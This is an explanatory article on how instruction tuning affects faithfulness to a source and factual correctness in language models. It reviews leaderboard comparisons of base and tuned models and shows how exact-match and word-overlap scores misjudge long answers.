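# Faithful to the source but weak on facts: long answers and unsupported content in instruction-tuned language models

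## Faithfulness, factual correctness and instruction tuning

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. People either ask the assistant a question outright or give it a document and ask for an answer or summary based on it. Both kinds of response should be true, and one based on a document should also keep to that document, a property researchers call faithfulness. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with factual correctness, partly because the word "hallucination" is used for failures of both, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

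### From predicting text to following instructions

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training starts with teaching the model to predict the next token from the ones before it, using a very large body of text. A model with only this kind of training is called a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and code are all public. Its base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state from its training without being given a document. The name comes from the parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

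A base model is trained to predict text rather than to help a user, so it may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tried to close this gap in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and later recipes keep much of their outline. They first trained GPT-3, a base model, to imitate responses written by hired labellers, a step called instruction tuning. Labellers then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate "reward model" to predict which response a labeller would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the tuned model so that its responses earned higher scores from the reward model. Training towards preferred responses in this way is called preference training. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO),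 skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Olmo 3's Instruct models were trained in three stages, with instruction tuning on about 2.15 million prompts, DPO on about 260,000, and then reinforcement learning. Any difference between an Instruct model and its base model may come from any of these stages, and finding out which requires testing the intermediate versions. The base model has also already seen some instruction data, which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included in the later part of base training.

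Preference training also tends to make answers longer. In the Olmo 3 data, the preferred response was often much longer than the rejected one, and before filtering the lengths differed by more than 500 tokens in about one pair in five. This was because the model that judged some of the pairs tended to favour long responses, and because the team built other pairs by taking the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. Large models write longer responses. A model trained on such pairs learns to write longer answers as well as better ones. The team countered this by removing conversational pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens, and accepted lower mathematics scores at that stage to get shorter answers. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the faults of their models.

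### Two properties of an answer

The source, also called the context, is the passage or document that the model receives in the prompt. Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer contains only what the source states or implies. Factual correctness, or factuality, is the degree to which the answer's statements are true. A statement is unsupported if the source neither states nor implies it, though the statement may still be true.

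In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha and colleagues (2023) had people judge the answers of four tuned models. They give the example of a user who asks where the band One Direction are from, with a passage about the band included in the prompt. GPT-3.5 answers that they are from London, England, and also mentions Mullingar, a town in Ireland. The passage supports London but doesn't mention Mullingar, which is also correct because one of the members grew up there.

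That answer fills two of the four possible combinations. The other two need different examples.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the source** | "One Direction are from London", with a passage that places the band there | "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street", with a passage that contains this sentence |
| **Unsupported by the source** | "One Direction are from Mullingar", with the same passage, which lacks the town | "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", in a summary of an article about the politician Zac Goldsmith |

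The Holmes case comes from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a hypothetical model that has the Baker Street sentence in its prompt but replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because the reply contradicts the source, while someone who works on open questions might disagree because the reply is true. Neither is mistaken, because they are judging the reply by different standards, and they would no longer disagree once each named the standard.

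In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe a model they trained to summarise BBC articles. One of its single-sentence summaries named a Conservative MP, "Zac Goldwin", who did not exist. The same summary correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not give the year. One sentence can therefore contain both true and false additions, and a check against the article alone would not distinguish between them.

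According to Liu and colleagues, "hallucination" first described machine translations detached from the original sentence, then summaries with content that the document did not support, and later almost any fluent falsehood. Maynez and colleagues divide unfaithful content into intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. Other authors divide hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlap between such schemes as a sign that researchers are still settling their terms. Because the broad sense of the word covers both false and unsupported content, a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which of the two a study counted. "Faithfulness" also has a second use. In *Correctness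 is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model relied on the cited document to produce its statement. It is not enough for the document and the statement to agree.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the distinction formally. Let *a* be an answer made up of claims *c*, and let *R* be the text against which somebody checks it. "R ⊨ c" means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and "R ⊨ ¬c" means that R contradicts c. Each criterion gives an answer the value 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

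- y_faith(a, R) = 1 if at least one claim c in a lacks support, that is, R ⊭ c.
- y_fact(a, R) = 1 if at least one claim c in a contradicts R (R ⊨ ¬c), or is a specific factual claim, such as a date or a name, that is untrue.

The criteria agree on a correct answer with nothing added (both 0), a correct answer with a false detail added (both 1), and a wrong answer that contradicts the reference (both 1). They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that R lacks, as in the Mullingar case (y_faith is 1, y_fact is 0). In this study R is a set of short reference answers to quiz-like questions, and the second formula depends on those answers being correct. If R were a passage containing a mistake, a true answer that corrected the mistake would count as a hallucination under both formulas.

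### How a model can have one property without the other

A model that repeats an error from its source document is faithful but factually incorrect. Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer can therefore have a correct citation. Researchers also create such cases on purpose in the test set NQ-Swap, where they replace the right answer in a passage with a random name of the same type, so that the faithful answer is false.

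The source may also contain nothing on what the answer adds. The model then draws on parametric knowledge, which may or may not be accurate. Adlakha and colleagues state that low faithfulness does not make an answer incorrect. How often additions are true depends heavily on who writes them. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark up single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Of the summaries that BBC journalists wrote, 76.9% contained something the article did not support. The researchers presumed these summaries were factual without checking them, because journalists often add true background. They did check the models' unsupported summaries, and found that even for the best model over 90% of the hallucinations were erroneous. Those were small models from 2020, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. But it does show why "unsupported" once worked as a rough proxy for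 "false". The proxy becomes less reliable as models' parametric knowledge becomes more accurate.

When there is no source document, faithfulness doesn't apply, and a model without other tools must rely on parametric knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues measured how much this can matter with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model answered 3.3% of a sample correctly from parametric knowledge alone, and 79.2% when it could search the web and read pages. Its performance with search tools is therefore a very poor guide to what it can state without them.

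### What each kind of task can test

A closed-book question, which the model answers without a source, tests only factual correctness. Liu and colleagues use the question of who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. A model that names Haruki Murakami is wrong, because Jon Fosse won. Faithfulness doesn't apply, since the model was given no document.

Summarisation is almost the reverse, because the article is the standard and outside knowledge does not override it. In an invented example from the same authors, a company's revenue misses analysts' expectations in the article but exceeds them in the summary. A reader can catch this error without knowing anything about the company. Summarisation can reveal something about factual correctness only if someone also looks outside the article, as the annotators of the BBC summaries did with Wikipedia and Google Search.

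Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds texts that seem relevant and places them in the prompt, can test both faithfulness and correctness. An evaluator can compare the answer with a reference answer to judge correctness, and with the retrieved passages to judge faithfulness. The evaluator also has to decide which information takes priority in a conflict. Liu and colleagues describe a user who places "Freedonia" on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital, while the retrieved article identifies Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film. A model that names a capital accepts the user's premise and contradicts the article, which counts as hallucination because the evaluator has ranked the article above the premise.

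Many question-answering benchmarks judge correctness by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer after minor normalisation, such as ignoring capitals and punctuation. Long answers fail this test even when they are right. For example, "One Direction are from London, England" scores zero against the reference "London, England".

### Tuning, length and the gap

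Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, compared base models with their tuned versions and suggested a trade-off, in which tuning improves faithfulness more reliably than factual correctness. The definitions don't require such a trade-off, and Ouyang and colleagues had earlier found improvements in both. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of outputs, compared with 21% for the tuned models, which had also had preference training. On TruthfulQA, a set of closed-book questions that invite common misconceptions, the tuned models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It is therefore unclear whether tuning creates a gap between faithfulness and factual correctness, and whether longer answers cause it.

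Length could be responsible in more than one way. A model that has learnt to elaborate may go beyond what the source supports or what its parametric knowledge covers, in which case the extra sentences are worse than the first one. But length can also raise an error rate without any change in the quality of individual claims. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with three claims has a 14% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and an answer with twenty has a 64% chance. Any score that fails a whole answer for one bad claim, as both of the formulas above do, will make the longer answer look much less reliable.

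The choice of criterion can itself add errors. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small tuned models, had a person label each for factual correctness, and had other language models do the same labelling. With a prompt that described faithfulness to the reference, GPT-5.4 flagged as hallucinated 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human annotator had passed. With a prompt that described factual correctness, it flagged 40 of them, but it now missed 17 answers that the annotator had marked as wrong. To test whether elaboration was to blame, the team removed the additional material from answers and applied the faithfulness-style prompt again. The share of correct answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so elaboration accounted for more than half of the false alarms in that test. However, the references were only a few words long, and a full passage would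 support more of what a long answer adds.

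## Benchmark scores of base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Hong and colleagues based their suggested trade-off on a leaderboard they published in April 2024. They tested 20 open models on the same 15 tasks without training them further, and classed six of the tasks as tests of factuality and nine as tests of faithfulness. The models date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

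A model's factuality score is the unweighted mean of its six factuality results, and its faithfulness score is that of the other nine. Both run from 0 to 100. These means combine very different measures. Some count exact matches with a reference answer, some count correct choices between fixed options, and two measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

### Seven tuned models and their bases

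Hong and colleagues compared seven tuned models with the base models they came from. An asterisk marks those that also had preference training.

| Tuned model | Base model | Faithfulness, base to tuned | Factuality, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat* | Llama-2-7B | 37.9 to 38.7 (+0.8) | 40.1 to 42.5 (+2.4) |
| Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | 37.9 to 37.1 (−0.8) | 40.1 to 51.4 (+11.3) |
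| Llama-2-13B-Chat* | Llama-2-13B | 39.8 to 42.3 (+2.6) | 44.5 to 44.6 (+0.1) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | 38.6 to 43.3 (+4.6) | 55.4 to 50.7 (−4.7) |
| Zephyr-7B* | Mistral-7B | 38.6 to 36.1 (−2.5) | 55.4 to 55.1 (−0.3) |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | Mistral-7B | 38.6 to 43.9 (+5.3) | 55.4 to 57.4 (+2.0) |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | Falcon-7B | 32.8 to 33.6 (+0.8) | 41.7 to 38.9 (−2.8) |

Faithfulness rises in five of the seven instruction-tuned models and factuality falls in three. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct and Falcon-7B-Instruct show both changes, as a trade-off requires. The mean changes, calculated from the table, are about +1.5 for faithfulness and +1.1 for factuality. Without Vicuna, however, the mean change in factuality is −0.6.

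Faithfulness changed by between −2.5 and +5.3 in the three models tuned from Mistral-7B. The choice of tuning data and method seems to matter at least as much as whether a model is tuned at all.

### Inside the averages for Mistral-7B

Mistral-7B-Instruct shows the largest trade-off, and Hong and colleagues also published the score for each task.

| Task | What the model has to do | Measure | Base | Instruct |
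|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Factuality** | | | | |
| Natural Questions | Answer real search questions, closed-book | Exact match | 30 | 18 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions, closed-book | Exact match | 71 | 52 |
| PopQA | Answer questions about obscure people and things, closed-book | Exact match | 29 | 20 |
| TruthfulQA | Prefer true options to common misconceptions | Accuracy | 43 | 56 |
| FEVER | Label a claim as supported or refuted | Accuracy | 75 | 75 |
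| True-False | Label a statement as true or false | Accuracy | 85 | 83 |
| **Faithfulness** | | | | |
| XSum | Summarise a news article in one sentence | Word overlap | 5 | 21 |
| CNN/DM | Summarise a news article in several sentences | Word overlap | 9 | 28 |
| RACE | Choose answers to questions about an exam passage | Accuracy | 41 | 42 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Answer from a passage, or recognise that it holds no answer | Exact match | 34 | 33 |
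| NQ-Swap | Answer from a passage with an altered fact | Exact match | 69 | 55 |
| MemoTrap | Avoid completing a text with its familiar ending | Accuracy | 39 | 60 |
| IFEval | Carry out detailed instructions | Accuracy | 16 | 30 |
| FaithDial | Spot unsupported replies in a dialogue | Accuracy | 79 | 70 |
| HaluEval | Spot hallucinated answers, given a passage | Accuracy | 54 | 49 |

Mistral-7B's rise in faithfulness comes from the two summarisation tasks and the two instruction-following tasks, each of which gained between 14 and 21 points. The mean of the other five tasks fell from 55 to 50. Among these, NQ-Swap, which tests most directly whether a model follows the supplied text over its parametric knowledge, fell from 69 to 55. Other tests with altered passages give a fuller picture. IFEval, one of the instruction-following tasks, has no source passage, and a model can follow all its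 instructions about form while making false statements. The improvement in "faithfulness" was therefore partly an improvement in following a requested format.

The summarisation scores are not much better as evidence. They use ROUGE-L, which compares a summary with a reference summary, not with the article. The XSum references are sentences by BBC journalists, and Maynez and colleagues found that these often contain information that is not in the article. A model could raise its score by adding similar background. The base model may also have scored 5 because it did not produce a one-sentence summary at all.

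Hong and colleagues also tried FactKB, a classifier that scores summaries for factuality. On XSum, the tuned Mistral and Falcon models scored 18 and 28 points higher than their bases, while the two Llama 2 Chat models scored 33 and 28 points lower. Word overlap for Llama-2-13B had risen from 13 to 17 with tuning, so the two measures disagree on whether tuning made its summaries more faithful. The team left FactKB out of the main results because it also gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama a lower score than the smaller one, against the trend elsewhere.

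Nearly all of the loss in factuality comes from the three closed-book tasks scored by exact match. TruthfulQA scores rose, and scores on the two labelling tasks hardly changed. All seven tuned models score lower than their base models on Natural Questions and PopQA, but higher on TruthfulQA. The average obscures this pattern because the losses and gains partly cancel out.

Exact-match scoring also affects the faithfulness scores. The mean score on the three tasks in which a model answers questions from a passage (RACE, SQuAD 2.0 and NQ-Swap) falls in six of the seven tuned models, although Vicuna's falls by less than a point. The score on RACE, where the model chooses between options, falls in none of them. The losses are in SQuAD 2.0 and NQ-Swap, where the model has to write an answer that matches the reference string.

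An example from the leaderboard shows how this can happen. The question is who voices Max in *A Goofy Movie*, and the altered passage names Hugh S. Johnson in place of Jason Marsden. Base Llama-2-7B answers "Jason Marsden", which contradicts the passage. The chat version answers "Hugh S", which Hong and colleagues present as the faithful answer. Both answers would score zero under a strict exact match with "Hugh S. Johnson".

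Some of the drop in scores on written answers may therefore reflect failures to match the reference answer rather than a loss of knowledge or faithfulness. The closed-book prompts reduce this problem by including eight worked examples with short answers for the model to imitate. Human judges would need to check how often exact match still rejects a correct answer.

### Llama 2's scores on TriviaQA

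About 8 points of Vicuna's 11-point gain in factuality come from TriviaQA. According to the leaderboard, base Llama-2-7B answers 9% of the questions correctly, and Vicuna, a version of it tuned on chat data, answers 56%. Tuning on chat data can hardly have added the answers to nearly half the questions, so the base model very probably contained them already.

Other measurements support this. *Llama 2* (2023), the developers' own report, gives the 7-billion-parameter base model's score on a TriviaQA subset as 65.8% with no worked examples and 72.1% with five. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, reran the leaderboard's tasks and got 64.6% on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, by contrast, the leaderboard's 27% is close to the developers' 25.7%, so the fault seems to affect only TriviaQA.

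It also affects chat models. Meta's own chat versions of Llama 2 score 9% and 10% on the leaderboard. The most likely cause is a mismatch between how these models wrote their answers and how the software prompted for or extracted them, but this is an inference, since Hong and colleagues do not explain the figure. The *common pitfalls* documentation for the test software, lm-evaluation-harness, lists the prompt, the number of examples and the filter that extracts the answer among the things to check when a score looks wrong. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the same software had earlier given the first LLaMA models scores on another benchmark, MMLU, that differed significantly from the published ones.

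The leaderboard's averages can be roughly corrected by using Huang and colleagues' TriviaQA results for the four Llama 2 models. This mixes two runs of the software, so the decimals mean little. Vicuna's gain in factuality shrinks from 11.3 points to about 2. Factuality now falls in four of the seven tuned models, and its mean change goes from +1.1 to about −0.5. Llama-2-13B-Chat now also shows a trade-off, bringing the total to three models. The correction gives the original claim somewhat more support, but three models out of seven is still not a consistent pattern.

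Small changes in wording probably don't explain the remaining differences. When Hong and colleagues reworded the instruction for Natural Questions five times, Llama-2-7B stayed at about 27% and its chat version at about 23%. But they used the same template for all models on each task, and they acknowledge that each model might do better with its own. The templates they list are plain text, without the markers used in training tuned chat models. According to the software's documentation, missing markers are one reason tuned models can score worse than expected.

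### The same tasks on newer models

Huang and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024 with up to 70 billion parameters, among them Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mixtral. Many of the tuned versions, including all the Llama and Gemma ones, also received preference training. Thirteen of the base-and-tuned pairs are ordinary attention-based models, which can use every earlier token when generating the next one.

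Faithfulness rises in 12 of these 13 models. The paper's summary table shows factuality falling in seven, but one of these falls appears to be a misprint. The table lists a fall of 0.98 for Gemma2-2B, while the individual task scores give a rise of 6.98. With that corrected, factuality falls in six models and rises in seven. Larger and newer models thus fit the weaker form of the claim, that tuning improves faithfulness fairly reliably but has no consistent effect on factuality.

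The number of model pairs in which factuality falls after tuning depends on how the task scores are averaged. The main factuality score includes three versions of TruthfulQA, on which tuned models tend to do well. When Huang and colleagues weight each task by its number of questions, factuality falls in nine of the 13 pairs and faithfulness rises in all 13. The faithfulness gain is again uneven, as instruction following improves in all 13 pairs while reading comprehension gets worse in nine.

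TriviaQA, the task with the faulty Llama 2 scores, has the most consistent results in the new run, with the tuned version scoring lower in all 17 pairs. The drop ranges from less than one point for Gemma2-27B to 24 points for Gemma-7B, with a median of 4. Mistral-7B-Instruct lost 19 points on the original leaderboard, but the later version in this run lost 1.6. Since the loss nearly disappeared between two releases of the same model, it is unlikely to be an inherent effect of tuning.

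The other four pairs are recurrent models, which compress what they have read into a running state of fixed size, or hybrids that combine recurrence with attention. Tuning did not raise faithfulness in any of them. Because these pairs also differ in ways other than design, Huang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They replaced a quarter or half of the attention layers in Llama-3-8B with recurrent ones, retrained those layers and then instruction-tuned the resulting models. For comparison, they reset the same number of layers but retrained them as attention layers. Tuning raised faithfulness by 4.3 and 4.5 points in the versions with only attention layers, and by under 0.2 points in those with recurrent layers. The benefit to faithfulness therefore depends on the architecture as well as the training data.

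### Comparisons in which answer length plays no part

If tuned models score lower on recall only because their answers are wordy, their scores should recover when wording doesn't affect the grading. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) provides the clearest test of this. In one part, Khalil and Mourad asked for the areas of lakes, countries and other places and accepted any number within 5% of the correct one. They gave the base model an unfinished sentence to complete, preceded by a few finished examples, such as one stating the area of Lake Victoria. The tuned model got the same text in one condition and a question through its chat interface in another.

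Base Gemma-3-27B answered correctly for 88% of 100 places. The instruction-tuned version, which also had preference training, answered correctly for 59% in chat and 58% when given the same text to complete as the base model. Format cannot explain a gap that large when both models receive the same prompt and only a number is scored. Khalil and Mourad also sampled 8 to 12 answers per question and checked whether the correct one appeared at least once. It did for 95% of places with the base model and 69% with the tuned model in chat.

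A larger closed-book test compared four pairs of models on 475 questions covering six kinds of fact. The models in each pair differed only in their weights. The tuned versions of Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-3-12B each scored 8.5 points lower than their bases. The tuned Mistral-Nemo scored 1.6 points lower, and the tuned Gemma-2-27B scored no lower. Tuning therefore lowered scores in some models but not others, which matches the wide range of TriviaQA losses.

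Khalil and Mourad's results show that facts became much harder to get out of the tuned Gemma, which is weaker than their conclusion that the model forgot them. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), models given further training in a specialist domain dropped from 65.0 to 44.0 in exact match on TriviaQA, but their scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. A model may therefore still select a correct answer from a list when it no longer produces that answer unprompted by options.

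Even multiple-choice tests can conceal losses, because a benchmark average treats one forgotten fact and one newly answered question as cancelling out. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared results question by question. They define forgetting *F* as the share of questions that a model answers correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it. Lucky guesses inflate this figure: two models guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would show 25% forgetting. With *k* options and accuracies *p* before and *q* after, they estimate the part due to chance and subtract it:

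F_chance = (1 − p)/(k − 1) × (1 − q)

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

For the coin-flipping models, both *F* and F_chance are 0.25, so the corrected figure is zero. Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting overall after instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Forgetting was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while there were substantial gains in mathematics. They add that apparent forgetting may be a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has, and that the gains may also reflect better elicitation.

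### Confidence and assertive wording

Tuning also changes how confident a model appears. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The tuned Qwen and Llama models also had preference training. The researchers counted the option each model gave the highest probability as its answer, so answer length could not affect accuracy. They then asked the model to state the probability that its answer was right.

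Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, while accuracy rose significantly in four and fell significantly in one. On a set of school science questions, Llama was right 82.2% of the time both before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. The base model's confidence was far below its accuracy, and the tuned model's was closer. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the tuned Llama's stated confidence was 91.8% and its accuracy was 68.4%. The error in stated confidence shrank in six of the nine comparisons, but the probabilities that the models gave to the options became less accurate in all nine. A rise in confidence therefore doesn't always mean that a model is overconfident, but it is weak evidence that the model knows more.

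In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) tested whether further tuning on fact-rich text makes a model more accurate. They compared models tuned on scientific papers with the general models these were built from. Most of the general models were already chat models, so the comparison doesn't directly measure the effect of going from base to instruct. Eighteen models wrote closed-book paragraphs on 2,500 scientific topics and then supplied references. The prompt set a target of 200 words each time to keep differences in length from distorting the scores.

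The science-tuned models had slightly lower factual precision, the share of an answer's separate claims that a relevant survey paper supported. Their median was 63.2%, against 66.7% for the general models. Their wording scored slightly higher for how certain it sounded, at 4.87 against 4.84 on a six-point scale, although they assigned lower probabilities to the words they wrote. These differences are small, and the comparison of factual precision is unreliable. In a check on 958 claims from two models, the automatic measure agreed with human annotators little better than chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The evidence on references is stronger, because the score for genuine references fell in all seven science-tuned models and a manual check of 115 citations found the automatic checker right about 90% of the time.

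## Human judgements of long answers, and the word-overlap scores tested against them

Exact match may have penalised the leaderboard's tuned models for answers that were right but wordy. People can check this by reading the answers. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha and colleagues had annotators judge 1,200 answers for correctness and 600 for faithfulness, then measured how closely a range of automatic scores matched those judgements.

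### Four models and three sets of questions

All four models were instruction-tuned, but on different material. Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, was tuned on more than 1,800 tasks. Over 200 of these were question-answering tasks, including the training questions from two of the study's three datasets. Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters, was tuned on examples written by GPT-3. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B-Chat also had preference training. The study compared differently tuned models but included no base models, so it cannot show what tuning changed.

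The answers to all the questions are in Wikipedia. Natural Questions has 3,610 queries that people typed into Google, HotpotQA has 7,405 questions that require at least two passages, and TopiOCQA has 2,514 questions that come up during a conversation. The reference answers average about two words in the first two sets and 11 in the third. The prompt contained an instruction to answer "given the following passages" but no sample answers, so nothing in it encouraged the models to be brief.

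For the correctness test, a search system supplied eight passages per question, or four for TopiOCQA. Adlakha and colleagues took 100 questions from each dataset, choosing only questions for which the search had found the right passage, so that any mistake would be the model's own. Two of four graduate students judged each answer, with a third verdict where they disagreed. They counted an answer as correct if it was accurate and gave the user the information requested. The pairs agreed on 92.42% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76.

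The faithfulness test used 50 questions from each set, and this time the prompt contained only the right passage or passages. The annotators marked each answer as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported. They agreed on 86.33% of answers, with a kappa of 0.71, so faithfulness was a little harder to judge than correctness.

### Scores that count shared words

Word-overlap scores are less strict than exact match. They compare lists of tokens, which here are simply words, after removing capitals, punctuation and articles. Let *A* be the tokens of the answer, *R* those of the reference answer and *K* those of the source passage:

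- Recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|, the share of the reference's tokens that the answer contains.
- Precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|, the share of the answer's tokens that the reference contains.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.
- K-Precision = |A ∩ K| / |A|, the share of the answer's tokens that the passage contains.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Canada. The reference is "Ottawa", the passage is "Ottawa is the capital city of Canada", and the model answers "Ottawa is the capital of Canada and has 1,017,449 people". Without the word "the", the answer has nine tokens.

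| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The answer is not identical to "Ottawa" | 0 |
| Recall | 1 of the reference's 1 token | 1 |
| Precision | 1 of the answer's 9 tokens | 0.11 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.11 × 1 / (0.11 + 1) | 0.2 |
| K-Precision | 5 of the answer's 9 tokens | 0.56 |

The four tokens missing from the passage are "and", "has", "1,017,449" and "people". K-Precision counts all four as unsupported, although "and" makes no claim. It compares the answer only with the passage, so it can't show whether the population figure is true. The score would still be 0.56 if the answer gave a false population for Ottawa that was also missing from the passage.

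Of these scores, only exact match takes word order into account. "Canada is the capital of Ottawa" has a K-Precision of 1, and "Ottawa is not the capital of Canada" has a recall of 1. Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge that recall can't detect a negation, but note that models seldom answer in the negative. They also point out that a model could get a perfect K-Precision by copying its whole prompt.

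### Correct answers that exact match rejects

The annotators judged 961 of the 1,200 answers correct. Exact match accepted only 22% of these, and only one of the 239 answers that the annotators rejected. With a pass mark of 0.5, F1 accepted 39% of the correct answers. The paper also gives 39% as the share that F1 wrongly rejected, but that can't be right, because the correct answers had a median F1 of 0.33, so at least half of them failed.

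To find out why correct answers scored so badly, the team examined the 448 with an F1 of 0.3 or less. In 60.81% of cases, the answer was just more elaborate than the reference. One HotpotQA question asks at which theatre the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist, and the reference is "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca's one-sentence answer repeated most of the question, named the composer and added that the theatre is in New York City. Three of its 20 tokens are in the reference, which gives an F1 of 0.26.

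Another 10.81% were answers to open-ended questions, such as what the Watergate scandal was, which can be answered well in many ways that share few words with the reference. The remaining cases included differences in detail, such as "1939" for "August 25, 1939", and answers that listed several correct items when each reference named only one. Using recall solves the problem with elaborate answers but not the one with open-ended questions.

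The choice of score also changes which model comes out ahead. Adlakha and colleagues compared the four models with FiD, a much smaller model trained specifically for each question set. These are the results on all of Natural Questions:

| Model | Exact match | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (specialised) | 46.57 | 54.45 | 53.93 |
| Flan-T5 | 41.16 | 54.03 | 50.62 |
| Alpaca | 8.84 | 48.82 | 19.50 |
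| GPT-3.5 | 1.41 | 57.98 | 16.22 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.64 | 59.28 | 9.78 |

GPT-3.5 is 45 points behind FiD by exact match but 3.5 points ahead by recall on the same answers. A low exact-match score alone is therefore poor evidence that an instruction-tuned model lacks the answer. Flan-T5 does well on both measures, probably because it had trained on Natural Questions and learnt to answer in the same short form. The leaderboard's factuality scores are unlikely to be this distorted, since its closed-book prompts included short sample answers.

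Recall has the opposite bias and favors long answers, which have more chances to contain the reference's words. An answer that lists three cities gets full recall if any of them is right. The answers that the annotators rejected still had an average recall of 0.23, compared with 0.85 for those they accepted. Llama-2's low F1 suggests that it wrote the longest answers, which may have contributed to its lead in recall.

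High recall also doesn't show that a model used the passages. The search found the designated passage for 36.79% of the questions in Natural Questions, well below GPT-3.5's recall of 57.98. Some of the other retrieved passages may have contained the answer, and some answers may have come from parametric knowledge.

The team used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each score with the annotators' verdicts. On their scale, 100 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Exact match reached 27.3, F1 47.3 and recall 60.0. GPT-4, which judged each answer using the question and the reference, reached 67.5. The team chose recall for the full question sets because GPT-4 was expensive and possibly biased.

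These results have held up under later checks. In *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 400 annotated answers from Natural Questions and found errors, including answers marked correct that had nothing in common with the reference. After they corrected the labels and dropped one unclear question, recall's correlation with the verdicts barely changed, rising from 55.02 to 56.89.

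Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, ran a similar test on eight later models from the Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They judged 1,288 answers to questions about supplied passages. The average correlation with their judgements, where 1 is perfect, was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best of three language models used as judges. No sampled answer from Llama 3.1 70B counted as an exact match, in some cases because the model had written "93.5%" where the reference had "93.5".

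Language models are also fairly reliable judges of recent systems' short factual answers. In *ListQA* (2026), a model judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 list items from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.5, more often than a word-overlap score did. Some papers still use exact match and F1, including *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026).

### What K-Precision counts as unsupported

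With the right passage in the prompt, Flan-T5 had a K-Precision of 94.0 on Natural Questions and GPT-3.5 had 65.5, meaning that about a third of the words in GPT-3.5's answers did not appear in the passage. The annotators found that far less of the content was unsupported. After excluding cases where the passage turned out not to be relevant, they judged 85.3% of the remaining 544 answers fully supported, 9% partially supported and 5.7% not supported at all.

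The annotators' standard was stricter in one respect, because a single unsupported detail stops an answer from being fully supported. If a third of the words in long answers had really been unsupported, far fewer of those answers should have passed. However, the 85.3% figure covers all four models and all three question sets, so GPT-3.5 may have done worse than average. The figure also doesn't show how much of Flan-T5's lead was real.

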